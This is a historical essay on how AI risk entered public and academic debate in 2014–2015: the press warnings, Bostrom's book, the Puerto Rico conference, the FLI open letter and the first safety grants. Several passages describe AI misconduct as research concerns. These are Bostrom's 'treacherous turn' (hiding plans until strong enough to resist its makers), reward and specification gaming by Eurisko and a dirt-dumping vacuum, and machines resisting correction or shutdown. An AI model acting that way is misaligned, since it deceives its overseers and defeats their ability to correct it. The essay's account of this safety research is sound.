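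Selman and Andrew Ng both sat on the 2009 panel, but they responded differently to the new results. Selman concluded that AI now needed safeguards. Ng knew the results at least as well, having built deep-learning systems at Google before he moved to Baidu, and in 2015 he was the sceptic whom journalists quoted most often against the warnings.

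## Press coverage and public warnings, 2014 to 2016

The warnings that journalists asked Andrew Ng about had begun in April 2014 with a newspaper article by the physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI professor Stuart Russell, and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Russell's part in starting the public alarm meant that the AI profession was not just reacting to celebrities. By the end of January 2015, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had also issued warnings. The attention made AI safety easier to discuss and fund, but it also gave researchers some reasons to stay away.

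### From Hawking's article to Gates's answer

*Stephen Hawking* (2014), the version that The Independent published on 1 May under a headline beginning with the best-known author's name, opened with the film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas. The four warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as fiction would be a mistake, "potentially our worst mistake in history". They noted that militaries were already considering weapons that choose their own targets, and that AI might later bring both great wealth and great economic disruption. They saw no fundamental limit beyond that, because no law of physics prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a brain does. They wrote that AI's long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all".

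Hawking and colleagues compared the experts' attitude to hearing that a superior alien civilisation would arrive in a few decades and carelessly telling it to call when it got here. They said that little serious research on the risks existed outside four non-profit institutes. This was roughly true in 2014, but they had an interest in saying it. Tegmark had just co-founded one of the four, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and he, Hawking and Russell all advised another, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The University of Cambridge (2014), where that centre is based, presented the article as a call for more research.

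Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in Britain that July and in the United States in September. Its central claim is that if an intelligence explosion happens, human extinction is a plausible default outcome. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017) reconstructs the argument from the book's chapters. In this reconstruction, superintelligence is a serious possibility this century, because there are several technical routes to it and because intelligent systems can help to improve intelligent systems. Such a system would be able to take control of every resource on Earth. Its abilities would not determine its final goal (the "orthogonality thesis"), so high intelligence would not guarantee humane aims. Whatever its goal, it would probably try to acquire as many physical resources as possible (the "instrumental convergence thesis", close to what Omohundro had argued in 2008).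 It would therefore be likely to take what people need to live, without any ill will towards them. The two named theses concern only a machine's goals. The argument depends mostly on the premise that the machine could achieve them, which a critic can doubt while accepting everything else.

Bostrom then asked how people might keep control. In Betz's summary, they could limit what the machine could do or shape its goals. Bostrom considered limits unreliable, since a superintelligence would think of actions that its keepers had not, and concluded that its designers must give it the right values. Testing might not show whether they had succeeded. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) described a possible "treacherous turn", in which a system too weak to resist its makers hides its plan until it has grown strong enough. Good behaviour in the laboratory would therefore be weak evidence of safety,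 which made the problem more alarming but also less attractive to experimental scientists.

The book also described Eurisko, a real program from 1981 that learned a naval war game by playing ten thousand matches and settled on a fleet of thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable. It won a national tournament, and after the organisers changed the rules, it won again the next year by sinking its own damaged ships. Khatchadourian (2015) retold the case in *The Doomsday Invention*, a long New Yorker profile of Bostrom, and judged that the book contributed rigour more than originality, since Bostrom had applied analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academic thought. Bostrom wrote that many of the book's points were probably wrong, and added in an endnote that he did not know which ones.

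Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sold well for a dense book by a philosopher, reaching seventeenth place on The New York Times list of best-selling science books for August 2014. The Financial Times' reviewer thought that society should start considering how to give machines good values, and The Economist found the book valuable although much of it was conjecture. The Guardian's reviewer wrote that the most sophisticated existing machines were intelligent only in a limited sense, but advised against dismissing the possibility of superintelligence altogether.

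Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave it far more publicity. In August he promoted the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October he answered an audience question about AI at an MIT aerospace conference. Live Science's *Elon Musk* quotes his answer. He said that if he had to guess, AI was probably the biggest existential threat, and that he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight". He also said that "we are summoning the demon", and compared AI's developers to the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon.

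Journalists emphasized Elon Musk's comparison of artificial intelligence to "summoning the demon" over his hedges. Musk had certainly meant to alarm people, but he had presented the danger as a guess and said he was inclined to favor regulation. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, wrote that Musk had warned "in no uncertain terms" and had called for an international regulatory framework. International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* reported that he had called on governments to begin regulating.

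Hawking's best-known warning also came in reply to a question, about the new software he used to speak. On 2 December 2014 he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself ever faster and people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. He added that the primitive AI already built had proved very useful. For balance, the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes Rollo Carpenter, who made the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter was betting that AI would be a positive force, but he expected full AI within a few decades and thought people might "conceivably" be destroyed by it. His comments did little to rebut Hawking's, and quoting a professor who doubted that such machines were coming at all might have given readers a better idea of the disagreement.

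During a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 28 January 2015, a user asked Gates how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be. Gates replied that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, but that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He wrote that he agreed with Musk and didn't "understand why some people are not concerned". Quartz ran the headline "Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary", though Gates didn't use the word "scary" in his answer.

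The warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates went back to a small circle and were not three independent opinions. Gates named Musk, The Fiscal Times (2015) traced Musk's concerns to Bostrom, and Hawking had written his article with Tegmark. Scientific American reported that all three men were responding to an initiative by Tegmark, but that seems too simple for Musk, whose August tweet was about Bostrom's book. The shared origin of the warnings does not weaken the argument, but the fame of the people repeating it added publicity and no new evidence.

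The press also changed the argument. *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015), an article in the *New York Times*, said that films such as *Ex Machina* seemed to confirm the three men's fears of "self-aware machines out to do harm to the human race". Neither Bostrom nor Russell had assumed that machines would be self-aware or wish to do harm. Khatchadourian thought that both sides had been caricatured, with headlines promising either doom or a reprieve from it, because they argued on blogs and in the popular press rather than in peer-reviewed journals.

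### Thirty years of articles in The New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, measured how newspaper coverage had changed. Ethan Fast was at Stanford, and Eric Horvitz had commissioned the 2009 panel. They collected every article The New York Times published from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million, and kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They used paragraphs because a single sentence often lacks the context to show what it is about, while people who label a whole article tend to miss the relevant passage.

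Three paid online workers rated each paragraph on two five-point scales, one for relevance to AI and one for how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and marked which of eight hopes and seven concerns it expressed. The hopes included better healthcare, and the concerns included job losses, military uses and loss of control. Fast and Horvitz dropped paragraphs with low relevance scores and grouped the rest by article. They then divided each year's count by the number of articles the newspaper had published that year, so that an increase in the newspaper's output would not be mistaken for more interest in AI.

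Coverage fell after 1987, when disappointed investors and customers had turned away from AI, and reached its lowest point in 1995. From late 2009 it rose steeply, an increase that Fast and Horvitz call dramatic, though they give no single figure for it. They say the cause is unclear but note that the rise followed the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the 2009 panel. The warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates cannot have started the rise, which began more than four years before the first of them.

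The coverage was much more optimistic than the headlines of 2014 suggest. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, and both kinds became more common after 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI, however, more than tripled compared with the 1980s. Worries about jobs and about machines without ethics also rose, as did hopes for healthcare. The subject keywords that went with AI in 2010–2015 included "doomsday", "driverless vehicles" and "start-ups".

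The figures for loss of control matter most here, but they are among the least reliable. The corpus had only 231 mentions in thirty years. Because individual hopes and concerns were rare, Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if at least one of the three workers had ticked it. When they checked this rule on military uses, 81% of the labelled paragraphs did express the concern. Requiring two votes removed all the false labels but lost 41% of the true ones. If the rule was equally accurate for loss of control, about forty of the 231 mentions were mistakes. Errors spread evenly over the years could not produce a tripling, but the errors might not have been even if some workers had just seen a film about killer robots.

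One paragraph they quote as an example of this fear comes from the 2009 newspaper story about the AAAI panel. The story counted as an article about losing control, even though the meeting ended in reassurance. Such a count can't show whether readers became more afraid or whether the scientists in the story were afraid.

Fast and Horvitz tested whether the trend went beyond one newspaper by training a program on the labelled paragraphs and running it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". Concern about loss of control became more common there too. In a sample of 100 posts, about 80% of the program's positive labels were correct. The result is some evidence of a wider trend, but Reddit users read the news and often post links to it, so the two sources are not independent.

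### Reasons to take part and reasons to stay away

Press coverage of AI risk meant that AI researchers had to have an opinion on it. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) began by noting that the media focused relentlessly on Musk, Hawking and Gates, which left open what the experts thought. Journalists asked professors, and students who had read the same articles could ask their lecturers. Professors who had no answer had some reason to look into the subject, even if only to dismiss it on informed grounds.

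Famous and respectable supporters also made the subject less embarrassing. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that "cranks" had traditionally occupied it, and that academics stayed away because they did not want to be confused with "flaky, crackpot type of things". By 2015 Martin Rees, who had once placed writers on the singularity at the visionary fringe, was among those giving warnings. He had since co-founded the Cambridge centre, and in January 2015 he wrote in the Evening Standard that nobody knew where the boundary lay between what might happen and what would remain science fiction. In October 2016 Hawking gave the opening speech at a second Cambridge centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. According to the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* (2016), he described history as "mostly the history of stupidity" and welcomed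 the study of intelligence as a change.

Politicians and donors took notice as well. Bostrom travelled nearly every month to give talks, including at Google's headquarters and to a presidential commission in Washington. Fast and Horvitz wrote that public opinion was worth studying partly because public concern can lead to regulation with "potentially serious repercussions". Musk pledged ten million dollars for academic research, and Khatchadourian observed that researchers applied for the money instead of mocking him. The funding may have mattered more to scientists who depend on grants than any argument in *Superintelligence*.

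The same publicity put other researchers off. A specialist in machine learning could reasonably expect anything he said about safety to appear beside a picture of a killer robot. Film imagery was hard to avoid. Hawking and colleagues had begun with a reference to a film, and even the computing profession's main magazine used the camera eye of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001*, to illustrate the web page of *Rise of Concerns About AI*, a sober article by Dietterich and Horvitz.

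Musk's remarks about regulation also deterred people whose work he might want regulated. Bostrom's book discussed the principle that society should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, and one policy that follows from it is to slow the development of superintelligence. But most people who wanted safety research did not ask for a ban. In a passage that Krakovna quotes, Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex argued that sceptics and believers hardly differed, because both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem, without panic or bans. He was trying to win over the sceptics and left out how differently the two sides rated the danger, but he had found a position they could agree on in public.

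Khatchadourian reported that it was difficult to take a middle position publicly, partly because Bostrom's book had polarised the debate. Many prominent researchers considered Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction. More researchers were beginning to think that there were serious questions to study, but most of them were busy with privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars. When Khatchadourian asked about this work, Bostrom was dismayed. He feared that it would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term", though he conceded that it might help to build bridges.

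### Dietterich and Horvitz's response

Dietterich and Horvitz, two leading members of AAAI, took a middle position in public. In their January 2015 blog post, they called it natural for new technologies to generate new anxieties. That October they published a longer response, *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main society for computing professionals. They noted that the warnings came mostly from outside computer science. They described progress on separate abilities such as vision and planning as slow but steady, and progress towards general intelligence as surprisingly small. Selman, who had served with them on the 2009 panel, had instead told his audience in January that progress was accelerating dramatically.

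Dietterich and Horvitz doubted that an intelligence explosion was possible, because it ran counter to what was known about computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because results in that field mostly concern algorithms that must solve every case of a problem, while a machine that designs AI would only need to do it better than people. They allowed that self-design might produce "significant jumps in competencies" and pointed out that a system with access to weapons or financial markets could be dangerous without being particularly intelligent.

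Most of the article is about more immediate risks. It discusses programming errors, cyberattacks (including tampering with the data a system learns from), the effect of automation on jobs and wages, and the handover of control between machines and people. A pilot who suddenly takes over from an autopilot may not know what state the aircraft is in, which has caused airline accidents. The remaining risk, named after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, is that a system will carry out an instruction literally. For example, a self-driving car told to get to the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 miles an hour among pedestrians.

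They wrote that many of the dystopian scenarios about superintelligence were variations on this theme, thereby connecting Bostrom's problem to ordinary engineering. They argued that a system should work out what people intend, judge whether most people would find the requested behaviour reasonable, and recognise when to stop and "ask for directions". Like Selman, they favoured monitoring a system while it runs. Computer scientists could study all of this with the machines they had in 2015. Their account leaves out the treacherous turn, however, which involves deliberate deception, unlike a car that drives too fast.

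Dietterich and Horvitz asked researchers and funding agencies to put more effort into software quality, cybersecurity and collaboration between people and machines. They also wanted deeper study of how superintelligence or anything else could lead to "even temporary losses of control". They said computer scientists must investigate such concerns even if they judged the risk very small and distant, and that the profession would have to develop safety practices if the risk turned out to be significant. They wanted a "two-way channel" with the public, which suggests more willingness to listen than the 2009 subgroup's plan to tell people that radical outcomes were unlikely.

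### Reassurance in 2009 and research in 2015

Public anxiety was a motive both times, as AAAI's terms of reference for the 2009 panel show. Horvitz later told Khatchadourian that he had known I. J. Good, who called many of his own thoughts "partly baked ideas", and that it was striking to see outsiders treat one of them as scripture. Horvitz thought it useful to ask whether the field could be proactive, even about improbable outcomes. McAllester was wary of firm reassurance and said that claiming 99% certainty of being safe for fifty years felt "like hubris".

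The 2009 meeting produced a reassuring report, while the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 produced an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and funding followed. But the 2009 panel had also recommended some research, and *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the origins of a long-running Stanford study to it. Dietterich and Horvitz were still offering some reassurance in 2015.

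It had become riskier for experts to offer reassurance about AI. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that machines would need another cycle of basic research, which he expected to last at least twenty years, before they could describe the content of an image. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the network did not understand what it saw. He may have been right, but his prediction had been about describing images, not understanding them. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, a member of the 2009 panel, told Khatchadourian that twenty-five years earlier he had felt there were "gaping holes" in the field's knowledge, but that he no longer did. He thought the missing part might be an architecture to combine existing ideas.

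The people raising the alarm had also changed. In 2009 the panel could treat it as coming from futurists and film-makers. By 2015 Russell was raising it too, and his colleagues could not easily dismiss the co-author of their textbook as someone who did not understand AI. The request was also easier to accept, because a scientist who thought extinction very unlikely could still sign a letter in favour of reliable systems.

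By Fast and Horvitz's count, press coverage of AI began to surge in late 2009, but the profession started no comparable research programme for five years, so publicity alone does not explain the change that followed. Of the other causes, grant money has the clearest link to that change, because professors who had read about AI risk for years without working on it could now apply for funding to do so.

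## The 2015 Puerto Rico conference, open letter and first research grants

The first sizeable grants for AI safety grew out of a private conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in January 2015. Within two weeks, leading AI researchers had signed an open letter calling for research on "robust and beneficial" AI, and Elon Musk had given FLI $10 million to pay for it. On 1 July FLI announced 37 awards, 30 of them led from universities. The letter was broad enough for people who disagreed about the risk of human extinction to sign it, and the grants covered a similarly broad range of research.

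### Three days in San Juan

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was less than a year old and relied almost entirely on volunteers. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of both Skype and FLI, paid for the whole conference, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). FLI's conference page, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), lists eleven organisers, whose standing made the invitation hard for professors to dismiss. They included the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the three founders of DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009.

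The group photograph shows 79 people. Roughly 35 of them worked or studied at universities. About half of these were in AI or computer science, and the others were in fields such as economics, law, philosophy and physics. At least ten people came from Google, which by then owned DeepMind. About a dozen came from the Future of Humanity Institute, CSER and MIRI, three older organisations concerned with AI risk. Most of the others were investors and company executives.

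FLI kept journalists out and promised to share nobody's talk or statements without permission. A forum post, *Slides online from The Future of AI*, pointed out that FLI did not make the conference public until it was over. FLI said it wanted to encourage candid discussion, and researchers who had seen their field illustrated with killer robots had good reason to want privacy. The secrecy also makes it hard to judge how far the participants agreed, since most accounts come from people who were pleased with the result. Even so, Wired soon reported on the most famous guest. In *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds*, published on 16 January, McMillan (2015) wrote that Musk had taken the stage to discuss an intelligence explosion.

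The first morning had review talks on the economy, law and the prospects for human-level AI, and Russell spoke about the long-term future. That afternoon the participants discussed how to gain the economic benefits of AI without harming workers. On Sunday morning Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon spoke on how and when researchers might create human-level AI. The organisers asked people to leave questions about machines' goals and ethics until four o'clock, so participants could argue about whether human-level AI was feasible without first taking a position on its dangers. The last morning was about law, including who should be liable when a self-driving car kills someone.

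The four o'clock session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Nick Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave talks. The panellists included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Vernor Vinge, whose ideas the 2009 panel had assessed without him. They sat with Shane Legg of DeepMind and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College, who both built AI systems or studied them professionally.

Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director later that year, arrived at the conference expecting to hear objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), he reports that he instead found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". This is a weaker claim than the one he had come to defend, and someone thinking mainly of unemployment or car crashes could accept it. Soares also wrote this the day before MIRI began a fundraising campaign. But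 he had little reason to invent his surprise, and the participants did go on to produce a joint text.

### The wording of the open letter

FLI published the letter a few days after the conference. The signatories wrote that AI was progressing steadily and its potential benefits were huge, so it was important to learn how to obtain them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They recommended more research to make increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They cited the 2009 AAAI panel as a precedent and said researchers could start on concrete problems immediately.

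The letter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), does not mention extinction, superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. It contains no dates, probabilities or calls to slow down. An engineer could take "robust" to mean that a car's vision system should still work in snow, while Bostrom could take it to mean that a machine should keep humane goals after becoming cleverer than its makers. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, openly preferred action to agreement. In *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), he wrote that the most interesting question about AI "isn't what we think about it, but what we do about it".

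People with sharply different views signed the letter. Prominent signatories included Bostrom and Yudkowsky, as well as Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Oren Etzioni, who had written the 1994 "call to arms" with Daniel Weld. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom reported that Etzioni called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (March 2015), Bengio worried that "crazy people" who believed the claims of extreme danger might attack AI researchers. Dileep George, who had spoken in Puerto Rico, said in the same article that researchers had a duty to teach the public the difference between Hollywood and reality.

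A signature therefore suggests that someone considered safety a proper subject for AI research and did not mind their name appearing publicly beside Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, but it is poor evidence that they feared for humanity's survival. The letter asked for only a little more research than the 2009 panel had, but this time researchers publicly signed the request, and FLI attached a list of research topics.

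More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the open letter by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The total passed 8,600 by the end of the year and eventually reached 11,251. Not all the signatories were AI researchers; they included Stephen Hawking and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Researchers can be a small share of the signatories to such letters. FLI's next one, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, had over 22,000 signatures by the end of 2015, of which a little over 3,000 came from researchers in AI and robotics.

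Some journalists took the letter for another warning of doom. The computer scientist Michael Littman complained of "harrowing headlines" and thought that machines would probably never enslave the human race (Littman, 2015). Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called the letter remarkably even-handed and accused the BBC of misreporting it. AI researchers could also read the text itself that December, when AAAI's magazine printed it as a letter to the editor from ten people. In that version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues (2015) again recommended the research.

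### The research priorities document

The letter came with a longer document, drafted with advice from the participants. The published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), began with problems that were already practical. For economists, it listed forecasting which jobs machines would take over, testing policies such as a basic income, and finding better measures of welfare than output per person. Lawyers and ethicists could study liability for self-driving cars, privacy, and whether anyone could define autonomous weapons precisely enough to ban them.

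"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" divided the computer science research into verification, validity, security and control. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification ("Did I build the system right?"), and validity means ensuring that such a system does nothing unwanted ("Did I build the right system?"). Security means protecting a system from attackers, and control means people can still correct a faulty system once it is running.

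Russell and colleagues explained the difference between verification and validity using the general form of a proof about a machine: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even if the proof is correct, the machine can still do harm, because the real environment may violate φ or ψ may be the wrong requirement. A robot might violate φ by meeting something its designers assumed it never would. The wrong ψ is a problem for a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can comply by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. The requirement should have been a clean floor. Proof cannot rule out this kind of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

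The long-term part of the document uses the same four headings for much more capable machines. The verification section discusses systems that rewrite themselves. A cautious machine might accept a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. But the logician Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent, sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so the machine has difficulty proving the safety of a successor that reasons by the same rules. The validity section discusses how a machine could learn human values. The security section discusses "containers" for systems that might misbehave outside them, and the control section discusses "corrigible" systems, which do not resist being corrected or switched off.

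A specialist in program verification could find familiar work in both halves. This arrangement made Yudkowsky's questions look like harder versions of accepted ones, and some were. For example, proving things about a machine that rewrites itself extends ordinary verification. It is less clear that studying ordinary software faults helps with Bostrom's treacherous turn.

Russell and colleagues justified the long-term half by comparing it to home insurance. People insure their houses although a fire is unlikely, and they argued that a modest investment in safety research is likewise worthwhile if there is a non-negligible chance that researchers will build very capable AI. They noted that experts had been wrong before about what was possible, as when Britain's Astronomer Royal called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. But insurance is worth buying only if the policy pays out. Nobody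 in 2015 could be confident that the research would reduce the danger from very capable machines, because nobody knew what such machines would look like.

They also rejected the charge that such research was "anti-AI". They wrote that AI researchers had a duty to ensure that the technology's impact was beneficial. This made safety part of the profession's job, as Russell had wanted.

### Musk's donation

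On 15 January, FLI announced Musk's gift. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, according to Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), adding that he agreed with them. The timing fits his explanation, since the first 70 or so people signed the letter before FLI announced any money. The prospect of a grant from Musk is therefore unlikely to explain their support, although conference attendees might have guessed that he would be generous. People who signed later knew about the fund.

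Musk had been saying for months that AI was dangerous, so the letter did not convince him of it. He had also spoken at the conference and was an adviser to CSER, so he may have decided to donate before the letter appeared. At most, he learned from the signatures that respected scientists would accept money for this work. His earlier warnings, including a remark about demons, had made him an awkward ally for AI researchers. It was easier for them to accept a gift justified by citing their own judgement than another such warning.

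FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, 89% of it on the research grants. At least fourteen of the 37 award winners are on its list of prominent signatories of the open letter. CSER (2015) had said that most of the fund would pay for technical work, and the rest would go to fields such as law, economics and ethics.

### The 37 awards

Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied, asking for $105 million in total. The 37 winners made up about 12% of applicants and received about 6% of the money requested. The Future of Life Institute's totals for the round range from $6.5 million in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* to $7.1 million in its annual report. The amounts on the list it published at the time add up to $6.70 million.

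The median award was $125,000 for up to three years, and twelve awards were below $100,000. Katja Grace, who studied the future course of AI at MIRI, received $49,310. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) explained that this and a little other money paid for one part-time researcher for about a year. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy, and no other award exceeded $343,000. The University of Oxford expected it to make Bostrom's institute the world's largest working on smarter-than-human AI (*Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015).

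Universities led 30 of the awards and received 89% of the money, counting IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute with university ties. Stanford had five winners. Seven awards went to non-profits, including two to MIRI totalling about $300,000. Sorting the awards by subject takes some judgement, because several would fit in more than one row.

| Subject | Awards | Total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, law, economics and forecasting | 11 | $2.67m | Bostrom's centre; human control of weapons |
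| Reliability, verification, security and explanation | 13 | $1.94m | Detecting unfamiliar situations; software proofs |
| Learning or representing human values | 7 | $1.31m | Inferring preferences; moral judgement |
| Self-modifying or human-level machines | 4 | $0.58m | Corrigible agents; reasoning about successors |
| Training | 2 | $0.20m | Courses in reasoning skills |

The three technical rows account for 57% of the money, so FLI kept to the plan that CSER had described. At least eight awards were explicitly about machines that match or exceed human abilities. These awards received 35% of the money, mostly because of the grant to Bostrom's centre. Among the 32 ordinary research projects, those on this subject received only 18% of the money.

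People who had attended the Puerto Rico conference did well in the grant competition. At least thirteen of the winners are in the conference's group photograph, and three of them (Russell, Selman and Francesca Rossi) had been on the organising committee. Almost two thirds of the winners are not in the photograph, so the competition also reached well beyond the conference group.

### Five of the projects

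Russell's project at Berkeley, "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning", received $342,727, the most of any research project. Its first part continued his work on machines that infer people's preferences from their behavior. Metareasoning is reasoning about which calculations are worth the time they take. It matters for ethics because a self-driving car about to crash cannot calculate every consequence of swerving. Its designers may have to give it a quicker rule that is usually right, and then someone has to work out how much worse the car's decisions are as a result.

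Thomas Dietterich received $200,000 to study what he called "unknown unknowns". Early AI programs worked in worlds like chess, where everything was known. From the 1980s, researchers used probabilities to represent uncertainty, but only about possibilities the designers had thought of. Dietterich wanted algorithms that could detect when something fell outside their model, then act cautiously and ask a person for help. Such a system would first ensure that its actions avoided unsafe outcomes and only then maximise utility. Weld and Etzioni's planner also put safety before utility, but it needed complete knowledge, which Dietterich's systems would lack.

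Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon and a former president of AAAI, also received $200,000, to make AI systems explain their decisions to people. She described the aim as greater transparency in robots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Users of an ordinary delivery robot would want such explanations too, but for the long-term problem, an explanation helps only if it describes the real cause of a decision rather than a plausible story.

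Vincent Conitzer of Duke, another recipient of $200,000, set out to build a system that makes plausible moral judgements. Many AI systems compare actions only by their consequences, while people also consider rights, promises, motives and family roles. His team of computer scientists, philosophers and psychologists planned to collect such features from moral theory and surveys, then use machine learning to find which ones affect people's judgements. They would use game theory and social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences, to decide how to weigh the features when they conflict. A system trained this way might also learn people's prejudices. The team hoped people would compare the system's judgements with their own and notice where bias had distorted them.

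Benja Fallenstein's $250,000 project at MIRI was the furthest from ordinary computer science. Fallenstein proposed developing simple mathematical models of very capable machines. The proposal compared this to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work in 1903, when he derived the basic equation of rocket flight long before anyone could reach space. One aim was to better model an agent with no incentive to stop its programmers from correcting its goals. Another was to learn how to locate a goal stated in one set of concepts within a world model that uses different ones, such as a goal about people in a model made of particles.

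FLI also funded a critic of this approach. Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA, who received $196,650, argued that proofs about self-improving machines depend on such unrealistic assumptions that they prove very little. He proposed that a machine should change itself in small, reversible steps and keep only the changes that experience supported. His method could be tried on real programs, but Bostrom's treacherous turn is a reason to doubt that a machine that behaves well in tests will continue to do so. It was reasonable to fund both approaches because so little was known.

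### Open Philanthropy's assessment

Musk's gift allowed about $6 million for the first round. The other $1,186,000 came from Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures and became Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its staff reviewed the applications with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded Anthropic, and concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. They considered the round the first explicit attempt to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety, and wanted it to go well partly because a good researcher whose proposal was rejected might lose interest in the subject.

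The extra money also solved an accounting problem. Musk's donation had to be paid out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. If FLI funded projects that lasted only one or two years, part of the third year's money would go unspent. Open Philanthropy paid for some of the shorter projects and persuaded the leaders of many others to spread their budgets over a longer period.

Open Philanthropy was "very impressed" by the applicants and thought that the review panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety groups. Unusually for a funder, it also published criticisms. FLI had given it an estimate of the number of high-quality proposals, based on a poll of the reviewers, but Open Philanthropy's staff found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied. They thought such problems arose partly because FLI was both a partner, which should have pointed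 out weaknesses in the proposals, and a fundraiser, which had a reason to present them favourably.

The small budgets may have done more harm. FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and four of the awards were between $98,000 and $100,000. FLI also limited overheads, the share of a grant that a university takes for its general costs, to 15%. Some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their universities. A long application for a small sum was hardly worth a busy professor's time. Between the two rounds, some applicants from leading institutions withdrew proposals that Open Philanthropy considered strong. Its staff suspected that the budget pressure was one reason but did not get to ask the applicants.

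They thought the withdrawals might also help explain why deep learning was somewhat under-represented. Only one of the 37 titles mentions it. Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech led that project, which was to study why image-recognition networks make mistakes when a picture is changed in ways people can't see, and how a robot could detect when its vision was unreliable. Deep learning had done much to convince researchers such as Selman that AI was advancing quickly, yet the first grants paid for little research on it. Much of the money went to logic, planning and probabilistic methods, in which many of the senior professors had made their careers.

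Open Philanthropy thought the main risk was that the research would contribute nothing useful to AI safety, and attributed that risk more to the state of the field than to FLI. It later gave FLI another $100,000 for general support, though it again had reservations about FLI's plans.

### New work and continued work

Some winners used the money to extend research that they would probably have done anyway. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon had already developed KeYmaera, a program for proving that machines such as cars and aircraft behave safely, and had used it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. He received $200,000 to adapt it to systems that contain more AI. The adaptation was real work, and verification was on FLI's list, but the award did not add a new person to the study of safe machines. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money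 elsewhere, but doubted that most of them would.

Daniel Weld, by contrast, was interested in the subject before FLI existed, and the grant gave him a reason to return to it. Twenty-one years after his paper with Etzioni, he received $200,000 for "Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning", which took up almost the same question for systems that learn and act under uncertainty.

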